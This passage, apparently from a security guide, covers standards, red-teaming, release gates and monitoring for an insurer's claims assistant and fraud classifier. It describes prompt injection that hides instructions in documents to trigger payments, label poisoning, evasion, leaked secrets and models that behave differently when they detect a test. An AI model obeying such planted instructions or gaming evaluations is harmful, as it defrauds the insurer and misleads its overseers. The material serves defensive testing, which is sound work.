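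The second project produces overlays, which are selections of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, each adjusted for one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. That outline would suit the insurer's fraud classifier, but NIST has not yet published one for the assistant, which carries more of the risk.

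Both projects have also changed their names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies don't have to alter earlier documents. The Profile's web page therefore has the new name, while the draft it links to has the old one. The overlays, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October. The most reliable way to find the documents is to search for "IR 8596" and "SP 800-53 control overlays".

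The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as the technologies that US law already calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the new name doesn't narrow what the documents cover. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but under the order's definition, the insurer's photograph classifier is an SI system. The order also calls for proposed legislation within 60 days on a federal definition of SI, so the wording of statutes may change.

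### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life cycle. The provider (roughly, whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service) must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must cope as far as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its later training.

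The cybersecurity part requires the system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves out the bribed claims handler, as does the definition of integrity that Mauri and Damiani used.

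An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if it has a stand-alone use on a list that includes employment, education and access to essential services. The insurance use on that list is risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The claims service handles motor and home claims, so it is probably not high-risk even if the insurer sells in the EU, though the insurer should confirm this with a lawyer. A model that priced the insurer's health policies would be high-risk.

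The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The reasons Parliament and Council give include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

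Some of the Act still applies to the insurer despite the postponement. The parts already in force include separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also requires all providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff, a weaker duty than the earlier one to ensure a sufficient level.

### The missing European standards

Article 15 will be easier to follow once harmonised standards exist. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains. If a company follows a cited standard, the authorities start by assuming that it meets the matching legal requirement, which is called a presumption of conformity. Companies may also meet the requirement in other ways.

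CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The companion standard on quality management was further ahead, with its formal vote closing on 11 June, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it that month as unpublished and not harmonised. Following either text therefore gave a company no presumption of conformity in mid-2026.

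CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is still worth reading because it is more specific about testing than ETSI's standard. It has separate clauses on tests for poisoning, evasion and loss of confidentiality, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on the events that should trigger a new test. It covers risks specific to AI and leaves ordinary network and software security to other standards. It is written for high-risk systems but can also be used for other systems.

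### The documents compared

| Document | Binding or voluntary | Addressee | Phases covered | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Design to end of life | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that develop or use AI | Whole life cycle | Advice only, with nothing to pass or fail |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Organisations that develop or use AI | Management of AI throughout its life | Auditors judge processes, not resistance to attack |
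| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary; preliminary draft | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Arranged by security function, from governance to recovery | Ranks security outcomes by priority; text not final |
| NIST overlays | Guidelines; one outline so far | Users and developers of AI, in five use cases | Arranged by use case | None settled |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design onwards, throughout the life cycle | An "appropriate" level, with no figure |
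| prEN 18282 | Draft; voluntary when final | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Whole life cycle | Promises "objective criteria" |

### Activities without pass marks

As the last column shows, these documents list activities but hardly ever define success. ETSI requires designers to ensure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but gives no attack success rate, number of attempts or level of attacker skill. A test of 20 attempts would satisfy ETSI's wording on testing as well as a test of 3,000 would, even though it would probably miss an attack that works 1% of the time. A company can therefore truthfully claim to follow the standard after learning almost nothing about its system.

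The usual reply is that the right threshold depends on how the system is used. Suppose a regulator allowed hidden instructions to work in 1% of attempts, and 50 malicious documents reached the insurer each year. An assistant that could only write summaries would produce one misleading summary every two years on average, and the limit might be stricter than necessary. The same limit would be far too loose for an assistant that could change bank details, because a fraud ring could reuse any document that worked. CEN and CENELEC write more generally that the effectiveness of security measures depends on the circumstances, including the data, the scale of the system and where it operates.

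A single number would also be easy to game. GPT-5 Mini withstood a standard attack template but not an adaptive search, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which test the supplier chose. If the standard specified the test, developers would train their models on it.

The reply is a good argument against a universal limit on attack success, but it doesn't justify leaving out everything measurable. A standard could require the owner of a system, whatever its use, to write down a limit before testing begins and to report the number of attempts and what the attackers knew. Some controls also have a pass mark that makes sense for every system. For example, no server should load a model file that fails its signature check.

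Another drawback of letting each organisation set the limit is that the people who want to launch a system may also decide how safe it has to be. ETSI lets system operators choose controls based on the controls' cost and the company's own tolerance for risk. The draft European standard similarly lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation, so a regulator at least has a written reason to examine.

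More detail may come. The draft European standard has a clause on acceptance criteria, but it shares one page with two clauses on testing and the start of another on documentation, so it can hardly contain pass marks for every attack and use. ETSI has already issued TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment, and has planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 in January 2026 as still in development, and there has been no public sign of its release since. Until it appears, a supplier that claims to conform to EN 304 223 is relying largely on its own reading of words such as "withstand", so the insurer should ask to see the test results behind the claim.

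## Security testing before release and the decision to release

The standards leave pass marks to the organisation, so the insurer has to write its own before anyone runs a test. (The insurer's figures are again illustrations.)

### From a threat to a pass mark

The team first turns each threat into a requirement, a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. It then chooses a test that would expose a failure and decides which result counts as a pass.

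| Threat | Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a repair estimate triggers a payment | Text in a document cannot make the assistant request an unjustified payment | 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, by attackers who know the defences | Upper end of the 95% interval for scenarios broken is below 10% |
| A thief with one staff login changes fraud labels | No label change reaches training without a second person's approval | From one test account, try to change 100 labels by every route, including the database and file imports | None of the 100 changes reaches the training set |
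| A doctored photograph passes as honest | The classifier still flags most known frauds after simple editing | Blur, crop and mask 500 fraudulent photographs that the classifier has never seen; count one as missed if any edit gets it through | Upper end of the 95% interval for the missed share is below 25% |

The label requirement concerns ordinary software, so a single unapproved change means the control is broken. The other two requirements concern trained models, which will sometimes fail, so their pass marks are rates.

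*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends a similar split. Its template sets hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, and minimum standards for audit evidence. The team may improve usefulness, speed and cost only within those limits. The thresholds vary with how freely the agent acts.

### The order of the tests

Tests that cost little and can remove a whole threat come first.

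| Test | When | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Before anyone builds the system | Permissions that the assistant doesn't need | Faults in the code and in the model's behaviour |
| Data and dependency checks | Before training and on every build | Unapproved labels, unsigned files, unpinned packages | Poisoned data with valid records |
| Automated attacks | On every build | Known weaknesses that have returned | Attacks that require knowledge of insurance |
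| Expert red teaming | Before the first release and after major changes | New kinds of attack, and small faults that combine into a large one | Failures that appear once in thousands of tries |
| Test of the whole system | Last, in a copy of the live service | Faults between components, such as a payment tool that accepts the same request twice | Anything the copy leaves out |
| Repeat evaluation of the supplier's model | At every new version, and monthly in case the supplier announces nothing | Changes that nobody at the insurer made | Changes between two evaluations |

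If the design review takes away the assistant's access to payments, for example, the later tests can concentrate on leaks and misleading summaries.

Testers can use a fixed list of attacks on each build, but passing it is only a minimum requirement. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that fixed templates covered agents' weaknesses poorly and unevenly, and did worse than the paper's own method, which rewrites the templates according to the steps the agent takes.

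Repeated runs can be expensive. According to *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, each check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments with his own software. His 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so the $5 to $15 range must apply to much more complex agents. The insurer could run a few scenarios on every build and the full set before a release.

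The supplier's model needs its own evaluation because models differ widely in their resistance to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its resistance. A change of model could therefore alter the insurer's risk severalfold, even if the insurer's own code stayed the same. The competition's rates don't transfer directly to a claims service, because participants chose their own targets and submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging.

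### Automated and human red teaming

In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (February 2026), Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari describe the usual setup for automated red teaming, which consists of an attack model, a target and a judge. The tester sets a goal, such as an unjustified payment. The attack model writes a document, the target reads it, and the judge scores the response. Adaptive versions repeat these steps until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Srivastava and colleagues suggest using a newer model as the judge and an older one as the attacker, because newer models more often refuse to write attacks.

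More queries don't always help. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and its results varied considerably from run to run. Restarting the search several times would probably find more than a single long run would.

For human red teaming, the CISO gives the testers a written scope that lists the systems, the goals, the test accounts and the conditions for stopping. Nasr and colleagues recommend also telling the testers about every defence. The testers learn how claims move through the company, try their ideas, log each attempt and repeat any successful attack to confirm it. After the repairs, they try again with variations.

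*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares red-teaming instructions for people with those for software agents. Instructions for people tend to be long and draw on expertise in a particular field, while those for agents usually describe harm in general terms. An off-the-shelf attack tool may therefore include nothing specific to repair estimates, so the insurer should ask a fraud investigator to help write the tool's goals.

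*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as getting a language model to reveal a secret. Participants who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

Two of their cases show the strengths of automated and human testing. One automated session made 614 attempts to read a protected database table, which few people would have had the patience to do. It succeeded with a misspelt table name, and the model refused the request but printed the table's contents in the same reply. In the other case, a person obtained the secret on the twelfth attempt by asking for the answer to a riddle whose answer was the secret.

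The 22-point gap probably reflects skill and persistence as well as method. Participants chose their own method, and those who can program an attack may be better attackers anyway. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. The researchers, who work for the company that runs the platform, also had to infer who used automation, partly from the number of requests.

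Nasr and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared a crowd of people with a single run of a search program. Neither study gave people and software equal time and skill, so neither shows which is better. Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend that people find promising ideas and software try the variations, although participants who mixed the two methods succeeded less often (63.1%) than those who used pure automation (76.9%). Those who mixed methods may have turned to software only after failing at a hard challenge by hand.

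Srivastava and colleagues also favour a combination, with automation doing most of the testing and experts handling the most complex or novel attacks. They selected 4,340 records from five databases, covering 2022 to 2025, but didn't combine the results into an overall estimate of how much automation helps. They excluded the main preprint server because its papers lack peer review, yet many of the studies they discuss are preprints, including those by Mulla and Nasr. Their claim that automation "consistently uncovers vulnerabilities" that manual testing misses is therefore closer to informed opinion than to a measured result.

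### Deciding whether an attack worked

*ATTCK-R* (2026) gives a formula for how a judge's errors distort the true success rate *s*:

$$\text{reported rate}=(1-\beta)\,s+\alpha\,(1-s)$$

Here α is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and β is the share of successes that it misses. In a comparison with human verdicts on 279 responses, α was 9.6% and β was 14.8%. If 24 of the insurer's 8,000 attempts (0.3%) really succeeded, a judge with these error rates would report about 780 successes (9.8%), and only about 20 of them would be real.

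Wrongly counting failed attempts as successes favours attacks that make many attempts, even if nobody intends it. If a judge makes this mistake on one failed attempt in 1,000, an attack that fails 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being recorded as successful at least once.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses to harmful requests, after an automatic judge had flagged every response as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless responses, but it also says that the number of responses fell as the harm score rose, which fits the counts.) Other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The researchers labelled only flagged responses, so the study cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

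The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. A buyer looking for the safer model would have picked Haiku based on the first judge's results and Sonnet based on the second's.

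Judges seem to do better when they can see what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), a model that read agents' activity logs agreed with people on 96 of 100 cases, and its four errors were all false alarms. *ACEA* (2026) lets the tester specify in advance what evidence would prove success, so that matching evidence settles the outcome without a model having to judge it. The payment tool's log can supply such evidence for the insurer. A misleading summary leaves no comparable trace, so people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts on summaries, including some verdicts of failure.

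### The release gate

A release gate is a checkpoint that a system may pass only once stated evidence exists and a named person accepts the remaining risk. In the insurer's test, attackers broke 3 of 40 payment scenarios. The observed rate of 7.5% is below the 10% limit, but the upper end of the confidence interval, 20.4%, is above it.

The release gate should use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate, because using the observed rate would give teams a reason to test less. A team that tried ten scenarios and saw no attack succeed could report 0%, although the upper end would be 30.8%.

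Bhardwaj adds the verdict "inconclusive" to pass and fail, for tests with too few runs to tell a real change from chance. The insurer's gate has four outcomes, because it can also change what the assistant is allowed to do.

| Result of the payment test | Decision |
|---|---|
| All fixed controls hold; upper end below 10% | Release with automatic payments up to $500 |
| All fixed controls hold; upper end from 10% to 25% | Release with reduced permissions: a handler approves every payment |
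| All fixed controls hold; upper end above 25%, but observed rate below 10% | Test more scenarios before deciding |
| A fixed control fails, or the upper end is above 25% and the observed rate is 10% or more | Refuse release until the team has repaired the system |

Attacks succeeded in 3 of 40 test scenarios, so the insurer releases the assistant but keeps a handler in charge of payments. More testing alone is unlikely to justify automatic payments. If the true attack success rate is 7.5%, the insurer would need about 600 scenarios to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 10%. A better option is to fix the weakness and test 40 new scenarios. If no attacks succeeded in those, the upper end would be 8.8%.

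The team may repair the three broken scenarios and little else. Srivastava and colleagues warn of systems that "pass the test but fail the goal", and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done so.

Someone outside the development team should keep the final scenarios secret and replace them after each use. The release record should also include every failed round, because repeated testing makes it more likely that an assistant will pass by chance. An assistant with a true failure rate of 10% has a 1.5% chance of a clean result on 40 scenarios. If the team makes ten changes that don't affect this rate and retests on fresh scenarios after each, the chance of at least one clean result is about 14%.

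Public testing has moved in the same direction. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round of their competition because fixed tests go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. New scenarios reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the organisers share attack data with the models' developers, who can train on it.

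In the insurer's release record, the head of data science signs for the photograph tests, the head of IT for the fixed controls, and the CISO for the attack tests. The head of claims then signs to accept the remaining risk, or the chief executive does if the worst case exceeds $250,000. Nobody who signs for evidence also accepts the risk. The signatures apply to one version of the system, so a new model from the supplier needs new ones.

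Product teams often complain that security gates delay launches, and automation can shorten the wait. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and contrasts this with the weeks that current methods take. The figures come from the developers' own case study, on a model against which about 85% of the attacks succeeded. Showing that a strong model has few faults takes much longer than finding faults in a weak one, and repairs take additional time in either case.

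Reducing permissions is probably a better response to the complaint than withholding the assistant. Based on the earlier estimates of staff time, withholding it would cost the insurer about $3,100 a week in lost savings, compared with about $1,000 a week for releasing it with a handler in charge.

### Estimating the loss

Before accepting the risk of automatic payments, the head of claims needs an estimate of what it might cost. The expected annual loss is the number of serious attempts a year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the loss from each success. A serious attempt here is one in which a fraud ring keeps changing its documents until one works or the ring gives up.

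| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 4 | 16 | Fraud investigators' judgement |
| Chance of success | 1.6% | 7.5% | 20.4% | The test of 40 scenarios |
| Loss per success | $2,400 | $24,000 | $240,000 | Five payments of $480; random checks; four days at the daily cap |
| Expected annual loss | $38 | $7,200 | $783,000 | The three inputs multiplied |

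The extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at their lowest or highest together. If the inputs vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 95% of its values inside the range shown, 95% of the results fall between about $300 and $130,000. The average result is about $20,000, nearly three times the middle estimate, because a few very large losses raise it.

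Automatic payments save $53,000 a year more than payments with a handler's approval. This saving exceeds the average loss from attacks but not the upper end of the range, so the calculation favours automatic payments, though not conclusively. Most of the range's width comes from the loss per successful attack, so spending on better attack tests would narrow it only a little. Lowering the daily cap from $60,000 to $10,000 would reduce the highest loss per successful attack to $40,000.

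Insurers normally estimate such frequencies from past claims, but here there are almost none. Suppose a similar assistant has run for two years with no known theft. The 95% upper bound on the rate is then about 1.5 thefts a year (3 ÷ 2). The middle estimates imply 0.3 thefts a year, which would give a 55% chance of no thefts in two years. A tenth of that rate would give a 94% chance. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one, and some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

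Outside data don't reliably show how often real attacks happen. Public databases miss unreported incidents, and competitions measure how easily attackers succeed under favourable conditions. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their competition results don't represent real-world attack rates.

### What the board sees

An attack success rate is of little use to directors unless they know which decision depends on it. The CISO's page should open with that decision in plain words: "Claims staff will approve every payment until the assistant passes a new test." It should then list the metrics, each with the limit the company set in advance.

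| Measure | Result | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment scenarios that hidden instructions broke | 3 of 40 (7.5%); could be as high as 20.4% | Upper end below 10% | Keep a handler's approval on every payment; fund repairs and a retest |
| Edited fraud photographs that the classifier missed | 100 of 500 (20%); could be as high as 23.8% | Upper end below 25% | Release the new classifier |
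| Unapproved label changes that reached the training set | 0 of 100 | 0 | Let the quarterly retraining go ahead |
| Production models whose server refuses an altered file | 30 of 40 | 40 | Fund checks for the ten others, listed by name, or withdraw them |
| Most that an attacker could take before staff notice | $240,000 | $250,000 | Leave acceptance of the risk with the head of claims |

The counts let directors see how close a result was. About six more missed photographs would have kept the new classifier out of service. No one could learn this, or whether the assistant can pay claims, from a single amber rating for "AI risk".

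The CISO should give the expected loss as a range, $300 to $130,000 a year for automatic payments, and explain that the number of attempts is a judgement. If the insurer, like most organisations in the IANS survey, had never attacked its own assistant, the first result should read "not tested", and the assistant should have no access to payments.

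## Keeping a system validated while it is in use

The signatures on the insurer's release record cover one version of the assistant, with one system prompt and one set of tools. All of these can change after release, and attackers can find new methods even if nothing else changes. (The insurer's figures are again illustrations.)

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, gives more reasons why a test result doesn't stay valid. Tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. The report collects practitioners' concerns and doesn't measure how long a result remains valid, so the insurer should retest whenever something changes, as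 well as monthly.

### Changes that call for a new test

ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), distinguishes planned triggers, such as system updates and scheduled reviews, from reactive ones, such as a security anomaly. The insurer's list could be more specific.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces its model | All attack scenarios, including some new ones; usefulness; false alarms |
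| System prompt | Staff tell the assistant to treat urgent claims more flexibly | All attack scenarios; usefulness |
| Retrieval data | The insurer adds repair manuals to its policy wordings | Source and hash checks; attacks hidden in retrieved passages; who can see which passages |
| Tool | The assistant gains a calendar that sends invitations | Design review; attacks that use the calendar, alone and with the older tools |
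| Permission | The payment limit rises from $500 to $1,000 | Requests just below, at and above the limit; payment scenarios; worst-case loss |
| User group | Claimants can now chat with the assistant | Injections and jailbreaks typed by users; access to other people's claims; usefulness for claimants |
| Newly published attack | Researchers find a new way to hide text in a scanned document | That attack, adapted to repair estimates; all attack scenarios if it works |

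The insurer could save time by testing several changes together, but a failed test would then not show which change caused the failure.

A system prompt can also change without permission. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times in 2025. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The insurer can detect such a change to its own prompt by comparing the live prompt's hash with that of the approved version.

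### Sixty unvalidated days

Suppose the supplier updates its model 12 times a year, each update goes live immediately, and the insurer needs five days to repeat its tests. The assistant then runs unvalidated for 60 days, or 16% of the year, even if every update passes. If one update fails, and fixing and retesting it takes another three weeks, the total rises to 81 days, or 22%.

With version pinning, the insurer's software requests one exact version of the model, and the insurer doesn't switch to a new version until it has passed validation. In a staged rollout, the insurer sends a small share of claims to the new version before sending the rest.

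| Arrangement | Days with an unvalidated version in service | Claims that version handles |
|---|---|---|
| Every update goes live at once | 60 | About 19,700 |
| 5% of claims go to the new version during the retest | 60 | About 990 |
| The old version stays in service until the new one passes | 0 | 0 |

Pinning delays any security fixes in the update by five days, and it works only while the supplier keeps the old version available. If the supplier gave 30 days' notice before withdrawing that version, the insurer could run its tests, spend up to 20 days on repairs and test again.

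A staged rollout limits the harm from ordinary mistakes better than the harm from attacks. If a new version handles a random 5% of claims, a fraud ring that files 200 claims will almost certainly reach it. The insurer should therefore start the rollout only after the tests pass, and should initially withhold payment permissions from the new version.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Pinning also depends on the supplier serving the version it promised. To check this cheaply, Chauvin and colleagues developed software that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. Fine-tuning or quantisation typically alters all of a model's weights, so even an unrelated prompt can reveal the change.

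The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests share the same servers. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over two periods and calculates the mean absolute difference across *n* tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Chauvin and colleagues tested it on five open models, with 58 altered versions of each. The AUC here is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one.

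| What the detector compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain. The difference in cost is very large. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so accuracy may differ for large commercial models.

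The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they instead compared consecutive 24-hour periods and flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

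They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.43 per endpoint per year for changes large enough to trigger the alarm.

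If the insurer's supplier made unannounced changes at the average rate of 0.86 a year, monthly tests would leave the assistant unvalidated for about 17 days a year, because each change would wait an average of 15 days for the next test, which would take five days. Checking for changes every hour and starting a retest within a day of finding one would reduce this to about five days a year.

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, and a dishonest supplier could recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that combining queries from different prompts improves detection. Neither approach detects prompt injection, which works without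 changing the model.

### Canary tests and alert thresholds

The letter "x" is a canary test, a small test that runs regularly to give early warning. The insurer also needs canary tests for the assistant's behaviour. Each day it could draw 50 documents at random from a large set with known correct outcomes and run them through a copy of the live service that has no access to real payments. Some of the documents would contain hidden instructions.

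Suppose the assistant normally fails on 2% of these documents, and failures are independent.

| Failures that trigger an alert | False alarms a year | Chance of an alert on the first day if the failure rate rises to 10% | Chance within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 29 | 89% | Over 99% |
| 4 or more | 6 | 75% | 98% |
| 5 or more | 1 | 57% | 92% |

The insurer could set two thresholds, so that someone reviews the results after three failures and the assistant automatically loses its tools after five. Some participants in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what to do once monitoring found an anomaly, so the insurer should write down the response for each threshold. The canary documents should also look like real claims, in case the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

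### What to log, and the cost to privacy

For each task, the insurer should log the claim number, the time, the model version, hashes of the system prompt and documents, the passages retrieved, every tool request and its result, and the name of any approver. These records may be spread across several systems, some of them the supplier's. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a barrier to monitoring. If every system records the same claim number, investigators can put the events in order.

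Logging full prompts helps investigators, but the prompts here contain medical reports. If the insurer receives 300,000 documents a year and logs their full text for 180 days, the logs hold about 148,000 documents at any time. Keeping the text for 30 days would reduce this to about 25,000. The claim file already holds the originals, so for most purposes the insurer need only log a hash of each document and a reference to it. Investigators could still work out exactly what the assistant read if the insurer also keeps old versions of its policy wordings and system prompt.

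Shorter logs still pose a privacy problem. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can identify people without their names. They also cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, which could prevent the insurer from sending a suspicious prompt to its supplier. The contract should specify what the insurer and supplier may exchange after an incident.

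### Telling drift from an attack

Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the correct answer, that makes the model less reliable. For example, insurance claimants buy new phones, or a hailstorm produces thousands of photographs of dented roofs. An attacker may make a much smaller change that is chosen to do harm.

ETSI's specification includes an example of drift monitoring that uses the population stability index. With *p* as the share of training data in each category and *q* as the recent share, the index is

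$$\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates major drift. Suppose 60% of the insurer's photographs normally get low fraud scores, 30% medium and 10% high. After a hailstorm, the shares change to 40%, 35% and 25%. The index is then 0.23, above the limit of 0.20 in ETSI's example.

Suppose a fraud ring slips 200 doctored photographs with low scores into a month's 40,000. The index would be about 0.00002, too small to exceed any sensible limit. The insurer's random checks of passed claims have a better chance of finding the photographs, and also provide correct answers to compare with the model's. Rao and colleagues note that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use.

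Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, can also help an attacker. In ETSI's example, a sales-forecasting model exceeds the drift limit with an index of 0.27, and the corrective action includes such retraining. If someone had poisoned the insurer's recent fraud labels, the retrained model would learn from them. The insurer should check who changed the labels before it retrains.

### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

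ETSI's specification replaces occasional audits with a cycle of automated checks. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and might reveal personal data.

| Step | What happens | Support-ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: Scoping | The organisation selects the requirements that apply | No readable personal data in outputs or logs |
| A1: Operationalisation | It turns each requirement into a measurable quantity with a threshold, a method and a schedule | At most 0.5% of outputs and log entries contain detected personal data; checks run weekly and at every deployment |
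| A2: Evidence | Software collects and measures the evidence | A scan looks for names, email addresses and telephone numbers |
| A3: Analysis | Software compares the result with the threshold | 0.3%, a pass |
| A4: Reporting | A report updates the system's status and links to the evidence | "Conformant" |
| A5: Follow-up | The organisation corrects any failure, and the next cycle checks the correction | Nothing to correct |

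The metric for the insurer's payment requirement would be the share of scenarios that attackers break, with an upper limit of 10% for the confidence interval. The evidence would come from the payment tool's log.

The specification calls for an assessment every time the organisation deploys a new model. This is stricter than ETSI's baseline standard, which only recommends treating a major update as a new version. The specification also lets one company's automated assessment query another's, so the insurer could include its supplier's current status if the supplier offered such a connection.

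When ETSI announced the specification, it said the method could detect failures "in real time". But the checks in the specification's two examples run weekly and daily, so a problem could go unnoticed for days.

### What the audit cannot automate

People have to decide whether a 0.5% limit is acceptable, even if software checks the measured rate of 0.3% against it. In the example, the engineers allow some detections because the scanner raises false alarms. At 300,000 summaries a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 900 flagged summaries, and the "conformant" status doesn't show how many contain real leaks. The scanner will also miss some leaks. ETSI requires organisations to identify uncertainty in their measurements, but its sample result has no sample size or confidence interval.

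Automated checks also test only the threats that someone has already turned into a measurement, so the insurer still needs human red teaming.

Under the specification, stakeholders review and approve the method at the start and after significant changes, and they review the results regularly. Each system has a named owner with authority to accept risks. However, an organisation may assess itself, in which case it chooses the threshold, measures the result and records whether it passed.

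One provision could weaken monitoring because it removes a risk from the assessment once the organisation accepts that risk instead of reducing it. The head of claims might accept a 7.5% attack success rate in March and never learn that a model update had raised it to 20%. The insurer should keep measuring accepted risks, because the decision to accept a risk depends on its measured level staying roughly the same.

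### Incident response for models

Suppose the assistant emails a claimant's medical report to a stranger. The response has five steps.

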